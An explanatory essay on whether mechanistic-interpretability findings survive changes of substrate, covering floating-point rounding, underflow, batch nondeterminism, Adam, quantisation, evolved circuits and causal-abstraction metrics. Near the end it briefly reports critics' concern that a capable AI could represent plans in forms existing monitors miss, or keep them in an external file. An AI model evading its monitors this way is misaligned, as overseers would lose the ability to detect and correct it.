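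Shuffling the captions, as Gröger and colleagues do, does not address this worry, because it tests only whether two representations are related at all, and two copies of the input would pass. They cite a different correction, by Cui and colleagues (2022), which removes the effect of similarity among the inputs before comparing networks. The worry is less of a concern when comparing photographs with captions, because pixels and letters have little in common on the surface. For Huh and colleagues, shared structure that comes from the world confirms the hypothesis. That structure explains why the representations agree, but it remains to be shown that the networks use what they share.

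The belief-state experiments offer better replies. A belief is a complicated function of the whole sequence, so a linear map should not be able to read it directly from the latest symbol. Riechers and colleagues report that random networks fail the same test, which shows that training had to create the arrangement. But this control may be too easy to beat. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) planted eight hidden states, arranged in a ring, in ordinary-looking text and compared a model trained on it with stricter controls. One control, which had seen the eight states just as often but had not learned how each constrains the next, had an R² only about 0.08 lower than the main model's. Most of the readable information in that experiment seems to come from recognising the current state, and a little from knowing how the states follow one another.

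In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models long strings of letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. The language models could hardly have learned those 30 in training, so they had to learn them from the prompt. Linear maps from the language models' activations recovered the beliefs, meaning the probabilities of the hidden states given the letters so far, with peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

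The researchers then changed the activations only within the directions that these maps had identified. Predictions stayed about as good as the untouched model's when the new values suited the sequence, but became much worse when the values were those for an unrelated belief. The models therefore use the information in those directions rather than merely carrying it as a trace of the input.

The intervention does not show that the models update their beliefs by the ideal rule. Although Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models already predicted well, the outputs of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, were typically only as accurate as a predictor that uses only the last three to five symbols. Its activations contained more information than its outputs reflected. Some results were also weaker or absent in the smallest model. Shai and Riechers co-wrote all four of the main belief-state studies,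 so replication by other groups would strengthen the evidence considerably. The best evidence for the step-by-step mechanism still comes from the one-layer transformer, where Piotrowski and colleagues could check the theory against the attention weights.

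## When the substrate changes what is computed

In the belief-state experiments, the way attention adds up contributions shaped the transformer's intermediate geometry, but the network still computed what its formulas specify. Computers do not always compute what a formula specifies. In 32-bit floating point, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while the reordered sum (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

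The format has 23 bits for a number's fraction, 8 for its exponent and one for its sign. Around 100 million, the numbers it can hold are 8 apart, so 100,000,001 rounds back to 100,000,000, just as the 16-bit count stuck at 2,048. The two sums are equal in algebra, so an explanation that treats a network as a formula over exact real numbers can't predict which result a machine will give. The difference is usually too small to matter, but a network can come to depend on it.

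### A linear network that computed a non-linear function

Mathematically, a deep linear network is equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums, because it has no rule φ between its layers. In OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017), Jakob Foerster describes a network of this kind that computed a nonlinear function, which weighted sums alone cannot do.

It relied on *underflow*, the rounding of very small numbers to zero. The smallest positive number that the 32-bit format holds at full precision is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 10⁻³⁸, which we can call m. The format can also represent numbers between 0 and m, called *denormal* numbers, with less precision. But TensorFlow, the software library Foerster used, switched these off in its own operations, so any result between −m and m became 0. Suppose we add 2.5m, −1.6m and m, whose exact total is 1.9m. If we add the first two first,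 we get 0.9m, which becomes 0, so the total is m. If we add the last two first, we get −0.6m, which becomes 0, so the total is 2.5m.

Foerster's code divides the first layer's weighted sums by 2¹²⁵ and multiplies the final output by 2¹²⁵. On paper the two steps cancel. In the machine, a weighted sum z survives the division only if its size is at least one half, because otherwise the result is smaller than m. Apart from the scaling, each unit in the first layer therefore applies the rule

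φ(z) = z if |z| ≥ 1/2, otherwise 0

This rule is not linear. For example, φ(0.4) + φ(0.4) is 0, but φ(0.8) is 0.8.

The usual training method, backpropagation, calculates how each weight affects the error using the network's formulas, which leave out underflow, so it cannot train the network to exploit underflow. Foerster instead used *evolution strategies*, which make small random changes to the weights and move them in the directions that improve the results. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the linear network trained by backpropagation correctly classified 94% of the training images and 92% of the test images. The network trained by evolution strategies, with activations small enough to underflow, correctly classified more than 99% of the training images and 96.7% of the test images.

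The two runs differed in both training method and scale, and OpenAI does not report running the second network with denormals switched on, which would have been the most direct test. Still, an exactly linear network is unlikely to score above 99% on this task, so underflow is a convincing explanation.

The substrate account predicts that if the library had kept denormals, the same weights would have computed a linear function and probably made more mistakes. The formulas predict no change. A finer structural model can fully explain this case by including φ in the algorithm. That model would apply to any machine that computes φ, whether through underflow or an explicit instruction.

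### Identical prompts, different answers

A language model gives a score to each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Chat assistants usually pick among the likely tokens at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the program always takes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time, but in practice it often doesn't.

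A common explanation for nondeterminism in language model inference is that the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order, so the GPU adds their results in a different order each time. Horace He disputes this in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Repeating one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time. The operations in a language model's forward pass generally fix the order of their additions in advance.

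The variation comes from the *batch*, the group of requests that a server processes together. A GPU runs small programs called *kernels*, many of which divide up sums differently depending on the batch size. When there are many requests, each core can complete whole sums by itself, but when there are few, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and then combines the parts. Splitting a sum changes the order of the additions, which changes the rounding. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which a user cannot see.

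Thinking Machines prompted Qwen3-235B, an open language model, with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers used kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. These kernels were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a speed test with a smaller model.

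If other people had sent the server more or fewer requests, a user who read "New York City" might have read "Queens, New York" instead. No description of the model's algorithm implies that its output can depend on other people's requests.

A structural account can still explain where the answers can diverge. If rounding changes each token's score by at most ε, the top token can be overtaken only if it leads the runner-up by 2ε or less. The two birthplaces presumably had almost equal scores. To predict which one scores higher, the account would have to include the order of additions in every kernel, and it would then describe only one version of the software on one type of GPU.

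The number format also matters, because integers add exactly in any order as long as the total doesn't overflow. Different kernels can still give different results in language models that do much of their arithmetic in 8-bit integers. *The Integer Alibi* (2026) traces these differences to the *epilogue*, the steps that follow the integer sums. It cites a similar result by Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra for ARM processors, where every version of the code produced identical integer totals.

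Small differences in arithmetic can also affect what a model learns. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates a model's answers while another uses them to update the weights. If the two programs round differently, the update uses slightly wrong probabilities. In a Thinking Machines experiment, reward collapsed partway through training when nothing corrected for this mismatch. Training went smoothly when the researchers either added a correction or made the two programs agree exactly.

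### Testing rival substrate explanations

Even when something in the substrate is clearly responsible for an observation, it may be unclear which part of the substrate it is. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) at Anthropic investigated such a case in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* by testing the possible causes one by one.

The *residual stream* is the list of activations that a transformer keeps for each position in a text. Every layer reads from it and adds to it through matrices of weights. Tim Dettmers found that, in large transformers, certain coordinates of this list hold values up to 20 times larger than any other. This is unexpected because no single coordinate should be special. One could rotate the whole list, as in the small network that stored its two inputs turned by 20 degrees, and adjust the matrices to match without changing the outputs.

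Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in a model with 200 million parameters. They measured it with *kurtosis*, which shows how much extreme values dominate a set of numbers. If features point in random directions, the kurtosis of the activations should be about 3. It was far higher in the model, but fell to almost exactly 3 when they described the same activations in randomly rotated coordinates. Something had made the original coordinates special, or what researchers call a *privileged basis*.

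The first possible cause was normalisation, which rescales the activations. The usual version subtracts the average over all coordinates and gives each coordinate its own learned scale, so it treats the coordinates differently from other directions. The researchers replaced it with a version that treats every direction alike. The new model performed just as well, and its extreme values were, if anything, more extreme.

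The second was finite precision. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested that, because adding numbers of very different sizes loses digits, a network might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. If the finished model depended on that separation, rotating it should noticeably harm it, since a rotation mixes the coordinates. The researchers rotated the model with the new normalisation, and its error rose only slightly, by much less than the error varied between models trained from different random starts.

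That test covered only the finished model, and rounding could still have had an effect during training, so they trained two more models with random rotations built in. One used the same rotation every time a layer read from or wrote to the residual stream, and the other used a different rotation for each read and write. Both models learned as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3.

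In the first model, however, the extreme values reappeared when the researchers viewed the activations in the coordinates the layers used to compute. In the second, where the layers did not share coordinates, the effect almost vanished. The cause therefore seemed to be how the layers compute and learn, not how the residual stream stores numbers.

This left the training rule as the most likely cause. Adam, a popular version of gradient descent, scales each weight's step using that weight's own past gradients, which measure how the network's error changes as the weight changes. Suppose the first gradient for two weights is (3, 4). Ordinary gradient descent moves them in the proportion 3 to 4, but Adam moves both by about the same amount. If we rotate the coordinates so the gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam moves only the first weight. The two Adam steps point in different directions, so Adam's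 result depends on the choice of coordinates.

Elhage and colleagues reached this conclusion by elimination. They accept that a mechanism they did not think of may also be involved, and they did not train a model without Adam. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, compares Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which does not adjust its steps weight by weight. Rotating a network's parameters, training it with SGD and then reversing the rotation produces the same model as training without the rotation, while doing this with Adam produces a different model.

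In a discussion of this work, Caples explains that nothing in SGD works against a privileged basis, but a random initialization is extremely unlikely to produce one. Caples also guesses that the privileged basis would persist if training began with Adam and then switched to SGD. How Adam aligns features with single coordinates remains unexplained.

If the same transformer were trained on the same data with SGD instead of Adam, it would not have extreme values concentrated in particular coordinates, which identifies the optimiser as the cause. The finished model's algorithm does not imply this, but a structural account of *learning* could explain it by including Adam's update rule. That account would apply to any network trained with that rule, on any chip.

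### Explanations at lower precision

In exact arithmetic, rotating the residual stream does not change a network's outputs. It can change them when engineers *quantise* the network, storing its weights or activations with fewer bits to save memory and time. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes extreme activations as the main challenge for quantisation. Some recent methods rotate the activations before quantising, which spreads the extreme values out.

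The simplest form of quantisation is *round-to-nearest*. The largest weight feeding into a unit determines the size of the steps, and every other weight moves to the nearest step. With b bits, the largest weight is 2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1 steps from zero, which is 127 steps at 8 bits, 63 at 7 and 31 at 6.

Rounding can break the equality network, whose output unit has weights of 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99. At 7 bits, −0.99 becomes −62/63, or about −0.984, and the network still answers correctly. At 6 bits, −0.99 is 30.69 steps from zero, which rounds to 31, so the weight becomes −1 and the network answers "yes" to everything. Rounding doesn't change the first layer, whose weights are all 1 or −1, so a researcher who examined only that layer would find both verdicts correctly represented and miss the failure.

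The opposite can also happen, and features can degrade while behaviour survives. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) used sparse autoencoders trained on two full-precision language models. Duan quantised the models, kept the autoencoders fixed, and compared each feature's activations on the same text before and after quantisation. A feature counted as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

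| Bits per weight | Pythia-70M: features surviving | Pythia-70M: change in perplexity | Gemma-2-2B: features surviving | Gemma-2-2B: change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | +1.0% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | +2.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | +14.7% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | +71.2% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | +371.1% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

At 7 bits, Gemma predicted text slightly better than before, although nearly a fifth of its features fell below the threshold. Most of the affected features were degraded but not destroyed. At 6 bits, no features had a correlation below 0.5, but at 4 bits more than half did.

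These percentages depend on the threshold. For Pythia at 6 bits, 80% of features survive if the threshold is 0.8, but only 44% if it is 0.95. A fixed autoencoder may also give a low score to a feature whose direction has shifted, even if the model still uses that feature as before. Duan applied the simplest rounding method to two small models and did not test whether the blurred features affect the output. Gemma's perplexity was unusually high before any rounding, so its improvement at 7 bits may not carry over to normal use.

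Zhou and colleagues provide causal evidence. They tested how well the open language model Llama-3.1-8B recalled facts after compression with GPTQ, a more careful method than round-to-nearest. They looked mainly at facts that the 16-bit model got right and the 4-bit model got wrong. Copying the 16-bit model's activations at the last token of the fact's subject into the 4-bit model made the correct answer much more likely. Setting activations to zero showed that both models depended on the same token and layers, though the effect was weaker in the 4-bit model.

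The 4-bit model therefore seems to use the same pathway to recall facts, with less precision. Even when it was wrong, the correct answer usually stayed among its top five candidates. In the 2-bit model, the correct answer fell thousands of places, and copying in the right activations for the subject did not help, because later layers could no longer process them. A structural explanation of how the model recalls facts can remain true at 4 bits even though some answers become wrong, but it fails at 2 bits. The experiments also covered three other model families and a second compression method.

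Internal states can change in ways that do not appear in the output. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) trained a linear classifier to tell whether a model was running at 16, 8 or 4 bits. Given the model's text, the classifier did no better than chance, but given the activations after the first quantised layer, it was right almost every time. The test does not show that the model uses the differences the classifier detected.

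Whether behaviour seems to survive also depends on what researchers test. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) finds that heavily compressed small language models still write rare words that they can no longer define. Average perplexity can miss this loss because common words contribute much more to the average.

*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) counted the neurons that contributed most to each model's predictions. After quantisation, two smaller models had more of these neurons and two larger models had fewer. A claim about which neurons matter may therefore not hold after quantisation, and the number of important neurons could change in either direction.

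Explanations of image classifiers have held up better. In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026), the image regions that two explanation methods highlighted continued to drive the predictions at 4 bits in all five architectures, but some architectures' explanation maps changed more than others'. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image classifier whose training accounted for rounding from the start. Converting it to 8-bit integers changed only 240 of 964,920 predictions and barely altered its explanation maps. In all 240, the original answer had led by no more than twice the largest shift in the scores (the 2ε limit).

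The 4-bit model would have correctly recalled the facts that Zhou and colleagues studied if it had kept its 16-bit weights. We can't predict which facts the model will lose from an account of the recall pathway, because the pathway is largely the same at both precisions.

A finer structural model can explain part of this by treating rounding as noise that drowns out weak signals first. Duan's results fit this model well. At 6 bits, only 5% of the Gemma features with the lowest peak activations survived, compared with 92% of those with the highest. Deleting the smallest weights instead of rounding damaged mostly the same features, so the pattern is not specific to rounding. But the noise model gives only probabilities, so a researcher generally needs to know the rounded weights to predict whether a particular answer will change.

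### Circuits that depend on their material

The physical hardware can also contribute to a computation in ways that no program specifies. The best-known example is an electronic circuit rather than a neural network, though an automatic search similar to training produced it. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a chip whose cells normally act as logic gates and can be rewired by software. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, using 100 cells and no clock. The task is hard because each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the faster tone lasts about 100,000 nanoseconds.

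Thompson began with 50 random wiring patterns and loaded each onto the real chip. A computer scored each pattern by how much its average output voltage differed between the tones, then made a new generation by combining and randomly changing the better ones. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked without visible errors.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held as many constant as he could without affecting the circuit's performance. Only 32 cells had to remain active. Some of these had no wired path to the output, so according to the logic diagram they could not affect it. One of them sent its output to no other cell, yet holding it constant severely disrupted the circuit. Thompson suggested that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects.

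The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked perfectly over the 10-degree range in which it had evolved, but made occasional errors at 43.0°C and 23.5°C. When Thompson moved it to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new region, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. Later attempts to reproduce the original circuit in a simulator and with separate chips failed.

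According to the logic diagram, neither the move nor the constant value on the unconnected cell should matter, but both do. A finer structural model could account for some of these effects by including the delays in the wires and the influence of neighbouring cells. Thompson notes that a full design on paper would need equations for the electronic and electromagnetic interactions of every piece of the chip, which is impractical. The quick recovery after the move suggests that much of the organisation carried over and only the details needed adjusting.

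Analogue neural networks can raise the same problem. Thompson cites the engineer Carver Mead, who designed neural chips around what semiconductors naturally do instead of choosing the functions first. In an analogue network, a component's electrical conductance can serve as a weight, and currents that meet on a wire add together. No two components are exactly alike, so two chips with the same intended weights may compute slightly different functions. Here the substrate account correctly predicts that swapping one chip for the other can change the output. A structural model can account for the difference if engineers measure each component and use the measured values as weights. If those values change as the chip warms up or ages, the model must also include temperature and age.

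## How to decide which level an interpretation belongs to

Engineers can test whether an explanation of a network depends on its analogue chip by replacing the chip with another. Researchers can make similar replacements at other levels, for instance by retraining a network from a new random start, but they disagree about what to look for. Some expect every network to have one correct set of parts, which would determine the right level. Others think the right level depends on what the explanation is for.

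### Is there one correct way to divide up a network?

Neurons and attention heads are easy to pick out, but each one often has several functions or shares a function with many others. Much interpretability research is therefore a search for better parts. Sharkey and colleagues (2025) called this aim "carving neural networks at their joints", a phrase quoted in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025). The phrase implies that the joints exist regardless of who is looking.

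*Parameter decomposition* looks for natural divisions in a network's weights. Braun and colleagues proposed a version in 2025 that splits the weights into components, which must add up to the original weights. The network should need as few components as possible on any one input, and each component should be as simple as possible.

We can try this on the small network that rotates its two inputs by 20 degrees. Its middle layer has four weights.

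| | Weight from x₁ | Weight from x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Unit h₁ | 0.94 | −0.34 |
| Unit h₂ | 0.34 | 0.94 |

Splitting this grid by rows gives one component per unit, and an input with only the first switch on needs both components. Splitting it by columns gives one component per switch, so the same input needs only one. The columns therefore meet the requirements better, and they separate the two switches even though both units mix them.

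However, the answer depends on which inputs we include. If the switches always went on and off together, one component could handle every case, and we would have no reason to separate them. Even a unique decomposition would describe only one network's weights, so a researcher would still have to check whether a second network's components do the same jobs.

Williams and colleagues deny that a network must have a single correct decomposition. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is more truly the mechanism than the others. A neuron's firing can be one step in a larger mechanism and can itself be explained by a mechanism, the opening and closing of ion channels. Researchers should therefore judge a decomposition by how well it helps them understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene, and the best decomposition may depend on their purpose. Philosophers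 call this view *explanatory pluralism*.

When researchers enlarge a sparse autoencoder's list of features, one feature often splits into several narrower ones, as if "name" became "first name" and "surname". This is called *feature splitting*. To a pluralist, both lists may be legitimate, while someone who expects a single correct list will see the splitting as a fault in the method.

The choice between lists of features need not be arbitrary, though. *Evaluating Explanations* reports that Ayonrinde and colleagues (2024) compared autoencoders by the length of their full descriptions instead of the number of active features. Picking out one feature takes about 10 bits with a list of 1,000 features and about 20 bits with a list of a million. A longer list is therefore better on this measure only if it describes the activations more accurately or with fewer features at a time. The measure avoided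 unwanted splitting of features and made the explanation unique, but only relative to that way of measuring length.

The purpose of an explanation can determine which of several true claims is most useful, but not whether a claim about one network is true of another. For example, an engineer who wants to edit GPT-2 Small needs to know which heads to change, but that need is not evidence that the same heads matter in GPT-2 Medium.

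Williams and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosophy of mind that helps separate such claims. The *content* of a representation is what it is about, such as a match between two objects. Its *vehicle* is the part of the network that carries the content, such as units u₁ and u₂ in the equality network. Researchers use "feature" for both. If the network were retrained, it might still represent a match but use different units to do so, so claims about content and claims about vehicles need separate tests.

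### Explanatory virtues that bear on the level

Researchers sometimes have to choose between explanations that both seem valid. For example, Wu and colleagues noticed in 2024 that the matrix and coset explanations of networks that combine reorderings contradict each other. *Evaluating Explanations* collects criteria for such choices from four traditions in the philosophy of science, calls them explanatory virtues, and treats them as signs that an explanation is true. The following virtues affect the choice of level. In the formulas, P(x | E) is the probability that explanation E gives to the observations x.

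| Virtue | Definition | How it affects the choice of level |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | P(observations already made \| E) | Often favours detail about the network under study |
| Fruitfulness | P(later observations \| E) | Favours claims that also hold for new inputs or networks |
| Co-explanation | log [P(all observations together \| E) / product of P(each observation \| E)] | Favours claims that connect several cases |
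| Simplicity | Few parts, a short description, or a short program that generates the explanation | Usually favours abstraction |
| Being hard to vary | No small edit increases log accuracy minus complexity | Counts against details that do no work |
| Lawfulness | The explanation appeals to a general principle about neural networks | Favours the widest claims |

As an example of co-explanation, suppose that ten networks with the same architecture all use algorithm A. One explanation is that each network ends up with A or B by chance, with equal probability. Another is that the architecture determines the algorithm for all ten, although we could not have predicted which one.

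Under both explanations, each network has a probability of 1/2 of using A. Under the first, the networks are independent, so the probability that all ten use A is the product of the separate probabilities, 1/1,024, and the co-explanation is 0. Under the second, knowing whether one network uses A is informative about the others, and the probability that all ten use A is 1/2. That is 512 times the product, so the co-explanation is log₂ 512, or 9 bits.

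Accuracy and simplicity can favor different levels. For example, one network compares pairs of shapes correctly, except that it treats a square followed by a diamond as a match. Suppose the simple algorithm allows for a 1% error rate. Over one pass through the 100 pairs, adding the exception raises the log accuracy by about 8 bits, but naming one pair out of 100 takes about 7 bits, so the two explanations score about the same. Over ten passes, the gain is about 81 bits and the exception still needs only 7, so the detailed explanation scores much better.

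But the exception is of little use to someone studying ten networks that each make a different mistake. The best explanation of all ten would be the simple algorithm plus a separate exception for each network. A researcher can therefore use the virtues to choose a level only after deciding which observations the explanation must cover.

*Evaluating Explanations* is most favourable to *compact proofs*, a method that turns an explanation into a proof that the network reaches a certain accuracy. A better explanation gives a stronger guarantee from a shorter proof. For example, suppose we extend the counting network to ten switches, all feeding into p and q. We could prove its accuracy by checking all 1,024 possible inputs. But because the network counts, its output depends only on how many switches are on. Once we verify that each switch has the same weight, we need to check only the eleven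 possible totals.

Gross and colleagues found in 2024 that more faithful explanations lead to shorter proofs and tighter guarantees. Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees this way for much larger models. Each proof also covers only the weights it was written for, so it cannot show how widely the explanation applies.

### Will findings about today's networks carry over?

Some writers on AI safety doubt that findings about the internals of present systems will remain useful. They argue that much interpretability research relies on two assumptions. The first, *fixity of structure*, is that the internals of AI systems will stay similar enough for current techniques to keep working as the systems become more capable. The second, *reliability of extrapolation*, is that researchers can use what they find in those internals to make dependable claims about safety.

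A new architecture could undermine the first assumption, and so could a change in what surrounds the model. For example, if developers start letting a model write its plans to an external file, a classifier that used to detect those plans in the model's activations may miss them, even though the weights are the same. The critics dispute the second assumption because networks can produce the same behaviour through different activations or pathways, as self-repair shows. They also worry that a capable system might come to represent something in a form that existing monitors do not detect.

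Mamba, a language-model architecture that updates a running state instead of using attention, supports both structural and substrate-level explanations. Ali and colleagues showed in 2024 that its computation is mathematically equivalent to an implicit form of attention. Because of this equivalence, tools made for transformers could work on Mamba too, but researchers had to adapt the software first.

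Other findings have carried over with less effort. The arrangement of belief states appeared in both transformers and recurrent networks, and periodic features appeared in most of the networks that learned modular addition. The critics use "substrate" for both the algorithm and its implementation, so a "change of substrate" could mean a new algorithm or just a new chip, and a finding may survive one change but not the other. Their argument is a good reason to test whether a particular finding transfers, but it includes no estimate of how often findings will fail to transfer, and most of the scenarios are still hypothetical.

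### Methods tested on systems with known answers

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a large language model, so researchers may not notice when a method gives a wrong one. They can check their methods on systems that engineers already understand.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a processor in early home computers and game consoles. Engineers understand this chip at every level. It repeatedly reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, often with a unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. A simulation gave Jonas and Kording the state of all 3,510 transistors and every wire while the chip ran three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

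An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several groups by their connections. Some groups were meaningful, such as one whose transistors store values between steps. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups did not show how the processor works. The complete wiring diagram was enough to simulate the chip perfectly but did not explain its organisation, much as a full list of weights does not explain the organisation of a neural network.

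Next, Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each of the three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered for only one or two of the games. Jonas and Kording think it would be grossly misleading to call some of these "Donkey Kong transistors", because the transistors perform simple functions, such as addition, that many programs can use.

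The experiment shows that this game would not have started without this transistor. But the claim should not be put at the level of games, because a different game might use the same transistor, and the same game might run on another chip that has no counterpart to it. Jonas and Kording think the results might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation instead of running a whole game. They also tried several methods of analysing the chip's activity, and conclude that these found interesting patterns but did not reveal the chip's hierarchy.

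These methods failed to *discover* the known organisation. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether researchers can still recognise a correct explanation when someone proposes one. It used ten simulated systems, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, a network of genes, several electronic circuits, the same MOS 6502, and a transformer that a program called Tracr had built from written instructions. For each system, the researchers supplied a detailed model, a correct higher-level explanation, a map between the two, and deliberately broken versions.

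They then compared more than thirty ways of scoring an explanation. Some checked only whether the explanation reproduced the system's outputs. Others compared how outputs respond to inputs, what information the internal states carry, or what happens after interventions. On a scale from 0 to 1, a good score had to give a correct explanation an error of at most 0.10 and a broken one an error of at least 0.15. The scores based on causal abstraction most reliably separated correct explanations from broken ones.

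One of these was a new score, the *causal abstraction error* (CAE). It turns the matching condition of Rubenstein and colleagues into an average:

CAE = average over interventions i of D[Run(H_ω(i)), τ(Run(L_i))]

As before, L is the detailed system, H is the explanation, and τ and ω translate states and interventions from one to the other. D measures how far apart the two results are, so the CAE is 0 if they always agree.

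The full version also disturbs parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. If those parts are irrelevant, disturbing them should not change anything the explanation describes. Méloux and colleagues tested the scores on six small examples in which the broken explanation looked correct on ordinary observations or failed only under particular interventions.

| Score | What it checks | Broken explanations detected |
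|---|---|---|
| Interchange intervention accuracy | The final answer after a swap | 2 of 6 |
| CAE without disturbing omitted parts | The explanation's variables after interventions on them | 4 of 6 |
| Full CAE | The same, plus the effect of disturbing omitted parts | 6 of 6 |

In the two cases that only the full CAE detected, something the explanation had left out was influencing the result. Another weakness of IIA is that it checks only the output, so an intermediate variable can take the wrong value without lowering the score.

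The evidence for the full version is narrower than the number of systems suggests, because in most of the ten the explanation left nothing out to disturb. Apart from the six small examples, only a logic circuit and the gene network tested the step of disturbing what the explanation leaves out. The researcher also has to judge what counts as left out. Units v₁ to v₄ of the equality network do not appear in the two-verdict algorithm, but they carry its result to the output, so overwriting them with noise would make a correct explanation look wrong unless the researcher first declares them internal steps.

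About thirty interventions were usually enough to tell correct explanations from broken ones. This figure comes from comparing a hundred scores of each kind, but a researcher with a new explanation has no correct one to compare it with. Rare errors also take more interventions to find. If an explanation is wrong about 1% of interventions, thirty random ones will miss the error 74% of the time, and it takes about 300 to reduce that chance to 5%. Méloux and colleagues confirmed on the Tracr transformer that the number needed grows as the error gets rarer and does not grow with the size of the network.

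None of the ten systems was a trained neural network, and the researchers wrote every map by hand. They acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass. The benchmark also counts two explanations of the MOS 6502 as correct, one in terms of logic gates and the other in terms of the instructions programmers use. A low CAE can show that a level is legitimate, but several levels of the same system can pass.

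### A procedure for assigning a level

The following procedure combines ideas from these debates and experiments. It is a synthesis, not an established protocol.

1. **State the contrast.** "Why did the model answer 'Mary' rather than 'John'?" may have a different explanation from "Why did it give 'Mary' a probability of 71% rather than 69%?"
2. **List the substitutions that the claim should survive.** These may include a new random start (the *seed*), a different width, another architecture, a lower precision and different hardware. Making the list beforehand prevents the researcher from narrowing the claim to fit the results.
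3. **Run the substitutions.** After each one, check that the system still shows the behaviour, then repeat the interventions that supported the original claim.
4. **Report the class of alignment map.** Use the same class for every system, and apply it to a network with random weights as a control.
5. **Test unseen inputs and interventions.** They should differ from the ones used to find the explanation in ways that the explanation treats as irrelevant.
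6. **Assign the level.** Choose the most general level at which the claim's counterfactuals still hold.

The third step requires more than correct answers, because the counting network and the difference network would both give those. If the behaviour disappears, as factual recall did in the 2-bit model, the result shows only that the explanation does not extend to a system without the behaviour. It does not refute the explanation of how the original network worked.

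Some substitutions keep the trained weights, while others require new training. Moving a trained network to another chip tests whether its computation depends on the chip. Training a network with a different architecture tests whether training finds the same solution again. If it doesn't, the new architecture may still be able to run the original algorithm, which a researcher could check by setting the weights by hand.

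Retraining a network once is not enough to show that a mechanism always appears. In Nguyen's experiments on modular multiplication, about 80% of random starts led to the same mechanism. At that rate, a researcher who tried only five starts would see the mechanism in all of them about a third of the time, and might conclude that it always appears. Even if it appeared in ten out of ten, it could still be absent from up to 26% of random starts, at the usual 95% confidence level.

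The full range of systems an interpretation applies to doesn't always match a single level, and stating the condition those systems meet is often more informative than naming a level. For example, counting switches by adding them one at a time works on many chips and in many architectures, but in 16-bit floating point it fails above 2,048. The claim therefore applies to any system that can represent every total it needs.

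### An example: choosing the right name

The earlier sentence, which names John twice and which a language model should complete with "Mary", is an example of a task called *indirect object identification*. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for this task in GPT-2 Small, some attention heads detect the repeated name, others reduce the attention it receives, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

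The contrast is "Mary" rather than "John". Three claims about it differ in scope:

- **Function:** the model prefers the name that has appeared only once.
- **Algorithm:** it finds the repeated name, suppresses it and copies the other.
- **Circuit:** particular heads in GPT-2 Small carry out these steps.

The table shows which tests already have published results. "Related" means that the experiments concern a different task or a different kind of change.

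| Test | Published results | What a researcher would still need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Removing parts of the model | Yes: Wang and colleagues tested the circuit this way | Measure direct effects too, because other heads may compensate |
| New names | Partly: in Pythia models, Sutter and colleagues' maps scored poorly on a new set of names | Test the three-step algorithm on new names and sentence patterns |
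| New random start | Related: Sun and Toneva altered components outside the circuit, without retraining | Retrain the same model several times |
| Different size | Yes: GPT-2 Small and Medium share a circuit | Vary the width alone, since the two models also differ in depth |
| Another model family | Yes: Pythia models share a different circuit, and Sun and Toneva's congruity scores also separate the families | Vary the architecture while keeping the training data and tokenizer the same |
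| Lower precision | Related: Zhou and colleagues studied factual recall | Repeat the interventions at 8 and 4 bits |
| Different hardware or kernels | Related: Thinking Machines studied ordinary text generation | Test prompts on which the two names have almost equal scores |

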